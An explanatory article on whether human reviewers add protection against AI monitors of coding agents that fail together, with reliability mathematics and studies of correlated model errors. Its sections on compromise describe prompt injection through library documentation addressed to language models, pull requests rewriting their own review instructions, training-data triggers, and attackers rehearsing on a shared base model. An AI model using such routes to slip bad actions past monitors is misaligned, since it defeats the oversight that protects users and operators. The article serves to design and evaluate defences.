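# Human reviewers as a safeguard against AI monitors that fail together

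## What does it mean to keep a human reviewer because people fail differently from AI?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out, for example by writing code and running commands. Agents produce work faster than people can check it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year and that review had become the bottleneck. Many organisations therefore use AI monitors, which are AI models that check another AI system's actions or output and can flag or block them. Most organisations also keep human reviewers, who can approve, refuse or question what an AI system does or produces. When an action needs a person's approval before it takes effect, there is a human in the loop.

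A common argument for keeping a human reviewer is that people make different mistakes from AI monitors. Two monitors with the same base model may miss the same bad change, and a person might still notice it. Much of this argument can be tested with measurements.

### An example pipeline

Suppose a company's customers want to stay logged in for thirty days, and an engineer asks a coding agent to make the change. The agent edits the login code, runs some tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that stays separate from the main code until someone merges it. The edit mistakenly lets the new thirty-day session survive a password change, so a thief who has stolen a session keeps access after the customer resets the password.

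Two AI monitors and one person stand between this fault and the customers.

The action monitor reads each command and file edit while the agent works, and can stop any of them before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real such monitor, aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

The review monitor reads the finished change and comments on it. Its settings determine whether it can do more. On the code-hosting service GitHub, the AI reviewer Copilot only comments by default, and its review does not count toward the approvals that a merge requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let its approval count, and can limit this to chosen file paths.

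The human reviewer reads the change, the agent's description of it and the review monitor's comments, and can refuse the merge. If the agent is Copilot and the repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count approval from the engineer who requested the change, so someone else has to review it.

That is a fairly generous picture of what the person gets. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a human reviewer may receive only a compressed summary, written by the very agent under review. Of the 63 public agent artifacts in its survey, only four clearly showed that the checker was independent of the agent. (The survey covers what developers make public, so some systems may separate their checks better than their documentation suggests.)

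### How the monitors can fail together

The agent and both monitors in the example descend from one base model, so they share a model lineage, meaning common base weights, training data, teacher models or training procedure. Models can share more or less of their lineage. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, treats overlapping training data separately from shared weights, because two vendors who train on the same public code share data even if they have never exchanged a model. Buying the second monitor from another company therefore removes only part of the shared lineage.

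Correlated failure means that two checkers miss the same cases more often than their separate miss rates would predict. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 of every 100 bad changes. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same change about once in 100. If they always miss the same changes, they both miss all 10, and the second monitor adds nothing. Failure diversity is the degree to which two checkers miss different cases, and with enough of it they could both miss fewer than 1 in 100. Ghanem expresses the departure from independence as a covariance. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) hypothesizes that a coding model and a reviewing model from the same family will miss mostly the same cases, because they are "two samples from the same prior".

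AI models can fail together because a task is hard for all of them, as well as because they share ancestry. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents from four developers 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous one. The agents completed about half the chains on average, but on the first attempt all ten failed the same 16% of chains, or around 45. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some requests were apparently hard for every model, whoever had trained it. The study tested writing code rather than checking it, but its result is a concern for anyone relying on a person to catch what AI misses, because what is hard for every model may be hard for people too.

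Lineage adds at least three further routes to joint failure.

Monitors can share a blind spot even without an attacker. If the base model learned from code in which sessions often stay active after a password change, the agent will tend to write that pattern and both monitors will tend to rate it as normal. Ghanem explains that when a model is disposed to produce a flaw, it also assigns a low probability to that flaw being wrong. The monitors may also have nothing to compare the code with, since the engineer's request did not mention password resets. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that without a written specification, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself.

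An attack can work on both monitors at once. Suppose the agent pulls in an outside library whose documentation includes a sentence, written for language models, saying that the security team has already cleared this change. Wording that fools one monitor has a good chance of fooling a closely related one. Ghanem cites experiments by Demontis and colleagues in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models shared structure. Ordinary product decisions can make such attacks easier. GitHub documents that Copilot takes its custom review instructions from the branch under review, so that teams can test edits to them. A pull request can therefore change the instructions for its own review.

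Models can also inherit the same behaviour from common training. Someone who plants poisoned examples in a training corpus may teach every model trained on it the same response to the same trigger. When the trigger appeared, the agent would insert a flaw and the monitors would let it through. Ghanem cites Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write exploitable bugs under a trigger condition and found that the behaviour survived later safety training. Even without poisoning, a common training process could in principle leave all three models with a goal that their developers did not intend and a tendency to pass each other's work.

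A monitor is compromised if it passes bad actions because of an attack, a planted behaviour or a goal of its own. Compromise is much harder to measure than a blind spot. A company can estimate how often its monitors overlook session faults by inserting some on purpose and counting how many they miss. It can learn little about a compromised monitor this way, because an attacker who can trigger the failure chooses which changes the monitor will miss.

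### Where the person stands

The reviewer in the example approves merges. Companies in 2026 also use human reviewers at other points, and their placement determines whether a person ever sees a change that both monitors missed.

The most demanding arrangement is for a person to approve each action. Under a baseline from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, an agent may read data without approval, needs one reviewer for low-risk changes, and needs stricter approval to move money, delete data or send messages outside the company. This arrangement is becoming less common for coding agents. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used an automated check by default instead of permission prompts, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

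Companies have been slower to give up human approval of merges. Adobe and Nuro, which Anthropic names as users of the automated check, still send the finished pull requests to engineers. Anthropic runs its own review agents on nearly every pull request in the company, but the agents do not approve any. Anthropic said in March that approval is "still a human call". However, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team's internal product, with about a million lines of code all written by agents, where human review of pull requests is optional and agents often merge their own work.

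In other systems, people handle only flagged cases. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its monitor has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In OpenAI's (2026) account of how it runs its coding agent Codex internally, an AI subagent approves low-risk requests, and an AI triage agent studies security alerts and sends its analysis to the human security team. People in this position correct false alarms and settle difficult cases, but they do not help with the login fault. Both monitors passed it, so it is never flagged for a person to review, however good that person would have been at spotting it.

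Auditors who read a random sample of what the monitors passed can find such faults, but only after the monitors have let them through. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends that organisations move an operation from prior approval to after-the-fact review once their records show that the agent's recommendations, the human decisions and the outcomes agree. If auditors then read one change in fifty, they have a 2% chance of seeing the login change. Sampling is a reasonable way to discover a fault that the agent keeps making, but it is poor at stopping a single irreversible change.

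Finally, people decide on plans and releases. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they think harder about plans. Someone reviewing a plan for thirty-day sessions would still have caught the fault only by asking what happens when the password changes. For model releases, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal advisory group recommend safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversee the decisions.

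### Four claims in one

"Keep a person, because people fail differently" bundles together four statements, any of which could be false while the others hold.

1. *Monitors of one lineage fail together.* If they mostly did not, another monitor would be a cheaper purchase than a person's time.
2. *People fail on other cases.* What counts here is the catch rate on missed cases, meaning the share of bad cases missed by the AI monitors that the next checker catches. A reviewer who finds 70% of all faults might find only 10% of the ones that got past the monitors, if those are the subtle ones.
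3. *People still fail on other cases while they work beside AI and under attack.* A reviewer who has just read "no problems found" may not look very hard, which is a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or its silence. A reviewer with hundreds of harmless requests to approve may stop reading them (approval fatigue). And an attacker who cannot fool the monitors can try to deceive or pressure the person instead, which is social engineering.
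4. *This is the main reason to keep them.* The first three statements could all be true and this one false, if some other machine could supply the same diversity or if people matter more for another reason, such as having someone who answers for the result.

### Who holds what

Some arguments for combining people and AI depend on their errors being independent. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calls uncorrelated errors the primary determinant of risk reduction when a person and an AI system work together. If the person spots 80% of hazards and the AI system 70%, and their misses are independent, only 6% of hazards get past both. Radpour proposes AI as a second check on tired laboratory staff, but the same calculation applies when people check AI. The detection rates are assumed, not measured, and Radpour warns that the most dangerous situation arises when people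 defer to wrong AI output and the errors become correlated.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that human errors spread across many reviewers and partly cancel, while models trained on similar data err in the same direction. It adds that a trick that works on one human reviewer does not transfer to the rest. This argument fits a scientific journal better than the example pipeline, where a single person approves the merge and no other reviewers' errors can offset that person's.

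Ghanem accepts that monitors of the same lineage are likely to fail together but denies that the remedy has to be a person. On this account, independence is a relation between two checkers, so a company has to measure it. Models of another lineage can provide some independence, as can deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules or proofs without a learned model. A human reviewer can lose independence by reading the machine's verdict first. Ghanem would still require human approval for a change to login code, provided that the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the agent's reasons. Ghanem's main grounds for giving people a lasting role, though, are authority and accountability.

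In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, objected that people who must repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, then slip to adequate, and that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web reports that he compared them to hospital nurses, who answer every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually miss a real emergency. His alternative is "accountability end to end", in which every agent has its own identity, the logs record on whose behalf it acted, and the person who deployed it answers for what it does, whether or not anyone approved each step. This is combined with fixed limits on what an agent may do.

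*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside critique of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to pursue hidden goals, raises a related worry. It grants that AI systems share failures more than employees do, and in the same passage lists alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation among the predictable failures of human oversight.

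Amazon's position is narrower than the headline suggests. AWS still wants a person to make the final decision when an agent could alter valuable production data, start a payment or send sensitive information outside. It objects to requiring approval for everything, because approval then becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate". In separate guidance on coding agents, AWS recommends required pull-request approval as a human checkpoint, which is the role of the merge reviewer in the example. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after an outage linked to advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

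So Brandwine's objection is a reason not to send a merge reviewer more than they can read, rather than a reason not to have one. It also shows that independence alone does not make a reviewer useful. Someone who approves everything catches nothing, yet their failures are statistically independent of the monitors' because they miss bad changes at the same rate whether or not the monitors miss them too.

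## How much protection does a reviewer who fails differently add?

A reviewer who overlooks exactly what the monitors overlook adds no more protection than one who approves everything, however skilled the reviewer is. Real reviewers share only some of the monitors' misses, so comparing reviewers requires a calculation that includes both how often each checker misses and how much the misses overlap. Reliability engineers developed this calculation in the 1980s for safety-critical software, where several teams write versions of a program separately so that one team's bug does not bring down the system. It applies to monitors and reviewers with little change.

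### From two miss rates to a joint miss rate

Bad changes come in many types. Let p(x) be the chance that the next bad change is of type x, and let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that the first and second checkers miss a change of that type. The checkers' average miss rates over all the bad changes that arrive are A and B.

Assume for now that on any particular change the two checkers slip independently. The chance that both miss a change of sort x is then a(x) × b(x), and the overall chance is the average of that product. To see how this differs from A × B, write each rate as its average plus a deviation, and multiply out:

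a(x) × b(x) = A × B + A × (b(x) − B) + B × (a(x) − A) + (a(x) − A) × (b(x) − B)

Now average over all the changes. Deviations from an average cancel out, so the two middle terms vanish. This leaves

P(both miss) = A × B + Cov(a, b)

where the covariance, Cov(a, b), is the average of the last product. It is positive if the changes that one checker finds unusually hard tend to be hard for the other as well. It is negative if each checker tends to be strong where the other is weak.

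Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad changes. A fifth of the changes are subtle, and each monitor misses 30% of those and 5% of the rest. If their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 9% of the subtle changes and 0.25% of the others, or 2% overall. If their misses were independent across all changes, both would miss only 1%. The extra percentage point is the covariance between their misses, and it can arise even if the monitors share no ancestry. A change that the first monitor misses has a 60% chance of being subtle, up from 20%, so the chance that the second monitor also misses it rises from 10% to 20%.

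The assumption about particular changes matters. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the same equation to a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, but uses a less restrictive model for radiologists who see the marks while they decide.

### Why hard cases push checkers together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modeled how one miss suggests a hard case, which makes a second miss more likely. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to a given specification. The proportion of these programs that would fail on an input measures how difficult that input is. Two programs drawn separately face the same difficulties, so a(x) and b(x) are the same function, and the covariance becomes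 the variance of the difficulty. This variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. So even if separate teams write their programs without any contact, the programs will, on average, fail together more often than if their failures were independent, unless difficulty is constant, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They compared this to tossing a pair of coins under varying conditions. Suppose two conditions are equally likely, and each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one and 60% under the other. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%.

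A discrepancy of one percentage point is small, but assuming independence can put the estimate off by a large factor when failures are rare and confined to a few inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a toy example with five inputs and four possible programs. None of the programs fails on the input that makes up 99% of the traffic. The average program fails 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. They actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. A good AI monitor may well fail in a similar pattern, with few misses overall and most of them in a handful of awkward cases.

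The same effect limits how much extra copies help. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs and the system takes a majority vote. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but takes seventeen when difficulty varies. In the example pipeline, any one checker with the power to block can stop a change without a majority. Adding more checkers from the same population lowers the joint miss rate towards the share of cases that all of them are certain to miss, but never below it.

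*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) avoids this by letting the two programs come from different populations, for instance because the teams must use different languages or testing methods. What is hard for one team may then be easy for the other. A covariance between two different functions replaces the variance, and it can be negative.

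Suppose a human reviewer replaces the second monitor in the example above. The reviewer also misses 10% of bad changes overall, but misses 2% of the subtle ones and 12% of the ordinary ones, perhaps because they skim routine code. Only 0.6% of bad changes then get past both the remaining monitor and the reviewer, which is less than if their errors were independent.

This is the best mathematical support for keeping a reviewer of a different kind, but it only establishes a possibility. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data and found it positive in one and negative in the other, according to Littlewood and colleagues, who call the negative case "rather a contrived one". Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They also point out that if the second method is very different from the first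 but much less reliable, a pair with one program from each method can do worse than two programs built by the better method.

### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The students wrote 27 programs, nine in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that they would not filter out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all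 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of these, eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 joint failures. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

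Some pairs overlapped far more than that. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 cases; if their failures were independent, we would expect about two. Another Virginia program failed on only 71 of the million cases, and two Irvine programs, each correct more than 99.8% of the time, also failed on all 71.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one checked for only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. The students came from two universities and had studied a range of subjects, but all had taken courses in mathematics and computer science. They gave "surprisingly similar" answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most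 trouble. The most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others.

So people with broadly similar training, working apart, can fail together far more often than chance would predict. A company that adds a second human reviewer to the first should not multiply their miss rates, and it has no obvious licence to multiply a person's miss rate by a monitor's either. (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI agents in place of the students.)

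The experiment was limited to a single problem and to programs of at most about a thousand lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. It was also controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some proponents of multi-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work. Still, Littlewood and colleagues note that three-program systems that went with the majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some were considerably worse than some single programs.

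### Putting a number on the overlap

The coincident-failure ratio is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the checkers failed independently. A value of 1 means independence, higher values mean correlated failure, and lower values mean the checkers complement each other. For Knight and Leveson's programs as a group, the ratio is 1,255 divided by 127, or about 10. For two checkers, it equals 1 + Cov(a, b) / (A × B). This gives a ratio of 2 for the two monitors that both struggled with subtle changes, and 0.6 for the monitor paired with the complementary reviewer.

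For an agent that writes code and a monitor that checks it, Ghanem gives an equivalent that a company could measure. It is the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio above one means that the agent's and the monitor's failures are correlated.

The same ratio can mean different amounts of overlap, depending on the checkers' miss rates. If two checkers each miss 10% of cases, the share that both miss cannot exceed 10%, so their ratio cannot exceed 10. If each misses 1%, the maximum is 100. A ratio of 8 therefore means close to total overlap for the first pair but fairly modest overlap for the second.

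What a company wants to know about its next checker is the catch rate on missed cases, and it follows directly from the ratio:

catch rate on missed cases = 1 − (coincident-failure ratio × the next checker's overall miss rate)

A second monitor that misses 10% overall, with a ratio of 2, catches 80% of what the first one missed. The complementary reviewer also misses 10% overall but catches 94% of what the first monitor missed. This catch rate depends on both skill and independence, and neither is enough alone.

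### When the monitors share a compromise

Varying difficulty makes monitors' failures fairly weakly correlated. A shared compromise correlates them more strongly, because every monitor of a lineage is then certain to pass the same bad action.

Suppose, for illustration, that a compromise makes all monitors of one lineage pass the same 1% of bad actions. Each monitor independently misses 10% of the remaining 99%. With three monitors, 1% of bad actions get through because of the compromise and 0.099% (99% × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) because of ordinary misses, for a total of 1.099%. The company can afford one more checker.

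| Added to the three monitors | Bad actions that pass every check |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.099% |
| A person who catches 5% | 1.044% |
| A fourth monitor of the same lineage | 1.010% |
| A person who catches 13.6% | 0.950% |
| A monitor of another lineage that shares the compromise half the time | 0.560% |
| A person who catches 50% | 0.549% |

The human reviewers in the table miss cases independently of the monitors. Their low catch rates of 13.6% and 5% are similar to those found in studies of how often people catch a rare dangerous action.

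Adding the better of the two weak reviewers, who catches 13.6% of bad actions, gives more protection than adding the fourth monitor, which catches 89%. The first three monitors have already stopped nearly all the actions that the fourth catches, and it catches only about 8.1% of the ones they missed. A human reviewer adds more protection than the fourth monitor by catching a larger share of those missed actions. The reviewer who catches 5% falls short of that, even though their errors are perfectly independent of the monitors' errors.

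Reliability engineers call the share of a checker's misses that comes from a common cause the beta factor. In this example it is only about 9%, since each monitor misses 10.9% of bad actions and the compromise accounts for one percentage point of that. But adding monitors reduces ordinary misses without reducing those caused by the compromise, so with three monitors the compromise accounts for 91% of the bad actions that get through.

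*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) measures this kind of waste by the number of independent layers, each with the typical miss rate of the real ones, that would produce the same joint miss rate. By that measure, the three monitors here are equivalent to about 2.04 independent ones, and adding the fourth raises the figure to 2.07.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses the beta-factor model to compare adding different reviewers with adding more of the same kind. If each reviewer misses 10% of cases, and shared causes account for more than one percentage point of that, then adding one reviewer of another kind beats adding any number of the same kind. Two independent reviewers would both miss only 1% of cases, while reviewers of the same kind would all miss the cases with shared causes. The comparison assumes that the different reviewer is as skilled as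 the others, but a human who catches only 13.6% of cases falls far short of the 90% assumed here. As the paper acknowledges, the model also leaves out hard inputs that reviewers with no component in common can still both miss.

How good the person has to be depends heavily on the size of the compromise. If it covers 0.1% of bad actions instead of 1%, a person must catch about 45% of the missed cases to match a fourth monitor. If there is no compromise at all, the bar is 90%. Someone who thinks that shared compromises are rare can therefore accept all the mathematics above and still sensibly spend the money on another monitor. (False alarms, which every extra checker adds to, are also missing from these figures.)

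The table also shows that a reviewer doesn't have to be human to add protection. Although the monitor of another lineage shares the compromise half the time, it lets through only slightly more than half as many bad actions as the fourth monitor. A person would have to catch about 49% of the missed cases to match it.

So far, we have assumed that the person's errors are independent of the monitors'. If the actions that the monitors miss are also harder for people to spot, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions in general may catch only 5% of these, and would then add less protection than the fourth monitor. The reviewer's catch rate therefore needs to be measured on the actions the monitors miss. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reach a similar conclusion about medical decisions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They show that whether combining a clinician's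 judgement with an algorithm's beats both depends on how well each corrects the other's errors, and that good average accuracy on both sides does not guarantee it.

### A table that assumes independence

Radpour projects that 6% of hazards will get past both a person who spots 80% of them and an AI system that spots 70%. The figure comes from a table of projected gains that can be tested against the formula. In the table's other two rows, 8% get past both when the same person works with an AI system that spots only 60%, and 15% get past both when a tired person on a night shift, who spots 50%, works with the 70% system.

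All three figures are the two miss rates multiplied: 0.2 × 0.3, 0.2 × 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.3. The covariance is set to zero in every row, so the table cannot be evidence that human and AI errors are uncorrelated.

The assumption makes a large difference. If we know only that the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI system misses 30%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Radpour's gain of 14 percentage points over the person alone could therefore be anywhere from zero to 20. With a coincident-failure ratio of 2, it would be 8 points. The argument is safer for the tired worker, because the AI system alone finds 70% of hazards, so the pair gains at least 20 points over the worker alone even with the greatest possible overlap.

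That lower bound holds only if the worker acts on every correct warning. Radpour acknowledges in the text that the gain depends on people's willingness to do so, but does not reduce the figures in the table to account for this.

### When an attacker chooses the case

All these averages depend on p(x), the mix of bad cases that arrive. For accidents, a company can estimate this mix from experience, but an attacker can choose it.

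Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the covariance formula to pairs of intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a computer system for signs of attack. Some security specialists had objected that probability does not apply because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the defender is still uncertain which attack will come next. They also observed that attackers control the mix of attacks, and this changes which numbers matter.

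The two monitors described earlier each miss 30% of subtle changes and 5% of the rest. On average, 2% of bad changes get past both, so someone submitting them at random would need about 50 attempts to get one through. An attacker who has learned which changes the monitors miss most often will submit only those, and will need about 11. If the complementary reviewer replaces the second monitor, the joint miss rate is 0.6% for both subtle changes (0.30 × 0.02) and ordinary ones (0.05 × 0.12). The attacker then gains nothing by choosing one kind over the other, and needs about 167 attempts on average.

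I chose those numbers to come out even, but designers can aim for something like it.

 

Under what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, each layer of defence should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. The two best detectors on the market therefore do not necessarily make the best pair.

A shared compromise is much worse when an attacker knows what triggers it. The 1% in the earlier example was a share of all bad actions, but this attacker can make every one of their actions set off the trigger. Three or even four monitors of the same lineage then stop nothing. The monitor of another lineage lets through 55% of these actions if the attacker cannot tell when it shares the weakness, and all of them if the attacker can. The person who catches 13.6% lets through 86.4%, which is poor protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only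 once. The protection is better against an attacker who needs five approvals in a row, who has about a 48% chance of getting them all.

Protection against an attacker therefore depends on whether any action gets past both checkers, and how much effort it takes to find and use one. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this effort with the internet's root name servers, thirteen sets of machines that direct traffic to the right addresses and can stand in for one another. If an intruder has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server, breaking into all thirteen takes thirteen times the work of breaking into one. If they all have the same software defect, it takes little more work than breaking into one. And if corrupting a single server is enough to mislead the rest, extra servers only give the intruder more places to try.

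Monitors built on the same base model can fail together, like the servers with a common defect. An attacker with access to that model can also practise in private until something works, so the company sees only the final attempt. The attacker can't practise on a copy of the company's merge reviewer. This makes an attack harder even if the reviewer's average catch rate is unimpressive, though deceiving the reviewer in some other way may turn out to be easy.

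Littlewood and Strigini recommend recording miss rates separately for each type of attack. An attacker can change how common each type is, but that alone does not change how often a checker misses a given type. The records also put an upper limit on joint misses without assuming independence, because two checkers cannot both miss a type of attack more often than the better one misses it. A company could keep such records for its monitors and reviewers by planting known faults of each type. If both miss nearly all the faults of one type, an attacker can rely on that type alone, even if the average miss rates are low.

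## Do AI monitors from the same lineage fail together?

Language models make many of the same mistakes, even when competing companies built them. Two copies of one model share the most mistakes. When the models differ, their lineage only weakly predicts how much their ordinary errors overlap, but it predicts much better whether a hidden trait passes from one to the other.

### Models share wrong answers

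The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71, to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time. Guessing at random among the three wrong answers to each question would have produced a match a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

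Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes a pair agree more. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6. On the smaller one, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered far more there. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair.

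These figures don't translate directly to monitors, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A monitor that can only pass or flag a change can give only one wrong answer on a bad change, which is to pass it, so the important number is how often two monitors miss the same change. Flawed tests also inflate agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a test of about 12,000, and attributes some of the near-unanimous wrong answers to mistakes in the test.

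Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers every question, including those that only one model gets wrong. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 80% of five-option questions right. By chance, both are right on 64% of questions and share a wrong answer on 1% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/4), so they agree on 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, their CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65) /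 (1 − 0.65), or 0.4, whereas independent models would score 0.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the better models made more similar mistakes. CAPA was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause. The link between accuracy and CAPA was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions. The data come from multiple-choice tests and are correlational, so they don't establish the cause.

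### Judges that share the mistake they are judging

An AI judge is a model that scores other models' answers, often without an answer key. A review monitor does much the same job when it checks a pull request that has no written specification.

Kim and colleagues simulated AI judges by counting an answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's own. Every judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared. Judges tended to overrate models from their own company the most.

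Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, which Ghanem cites, found that models recognise and favour their own output. Goel and colleagues extend this finding to the output of any model that makes similar mistakes, so buying the monitor from another company may not remove the bias.

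The overlap persists in much newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with a known better answer. The three judges were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete overlap, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Because each judge erred about 8% of the time, that ratio could not be much higher than 12.

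At those rates, a second judge would disagree with only about 40% of the first judge's mistakes, whereas an independent judge of the same accuracy would disagree with 92%. Even a coin toss would disagree with half of them. (It would also disagree with half of the correct verdicts, which is why nobody uses one.)

Hard cases seem to explain little of this, even though they can make even unrelated checkers fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The test had 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the people disagreed. On this test, difficulty explained about 7% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and an independent panel. With finer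 measurement, it explained at most about a third of the gap on any of three datasets. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by which items weaker models got wrong, and adjusting for this left the correlation among leading judges practically unchanged on the same 400 pairs.

So the cases that strong models get wrong together are often not the ones that people disagree about or that weaker models get wrong. This gives some reason to hope that a person will notice what the models miss. However, Kohli treated the majority human label as the correct answer, so some of the joint errors may be interpretations that models share and most people reject, rather than plain mistakes.

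### Agents that fail at the same task

A pipeline involves doing work as well as judging answers. Three studies from 2026 had models do the work and used fixed tests to determine which models failed.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) varied how much two agents had in common. They published their hypotheses in advance and ran 18,000 small retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, in which one agent did its part and handed over to a second. When both agents ran the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 of 6,000 tasks, and both failed on 2,177, or 36.3%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6%. The observed rate is about 2.5 times that, which is close to the highest possible ratio when each agent's failure rate is near 40%.

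Some of that overlap may come from the handover, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues saw similar overlap in two other set-ups where the agents could not see each other's work. The main experiment used fairly small models that failed often, so we can infer little about leading models from its absolute figures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many programs shared a geometric fault. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they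 used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of the 48 programs and took each trio's majority answer. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of trios never failed. The improvement came mostly from outvoting bad programs, including one that failed 10,469 times on its own. The trios that did fail had about 416 failures on average, and none had more than 419. This suggests that voting removed the failures caused by individual faults but almost none of those caused by the shared fault.

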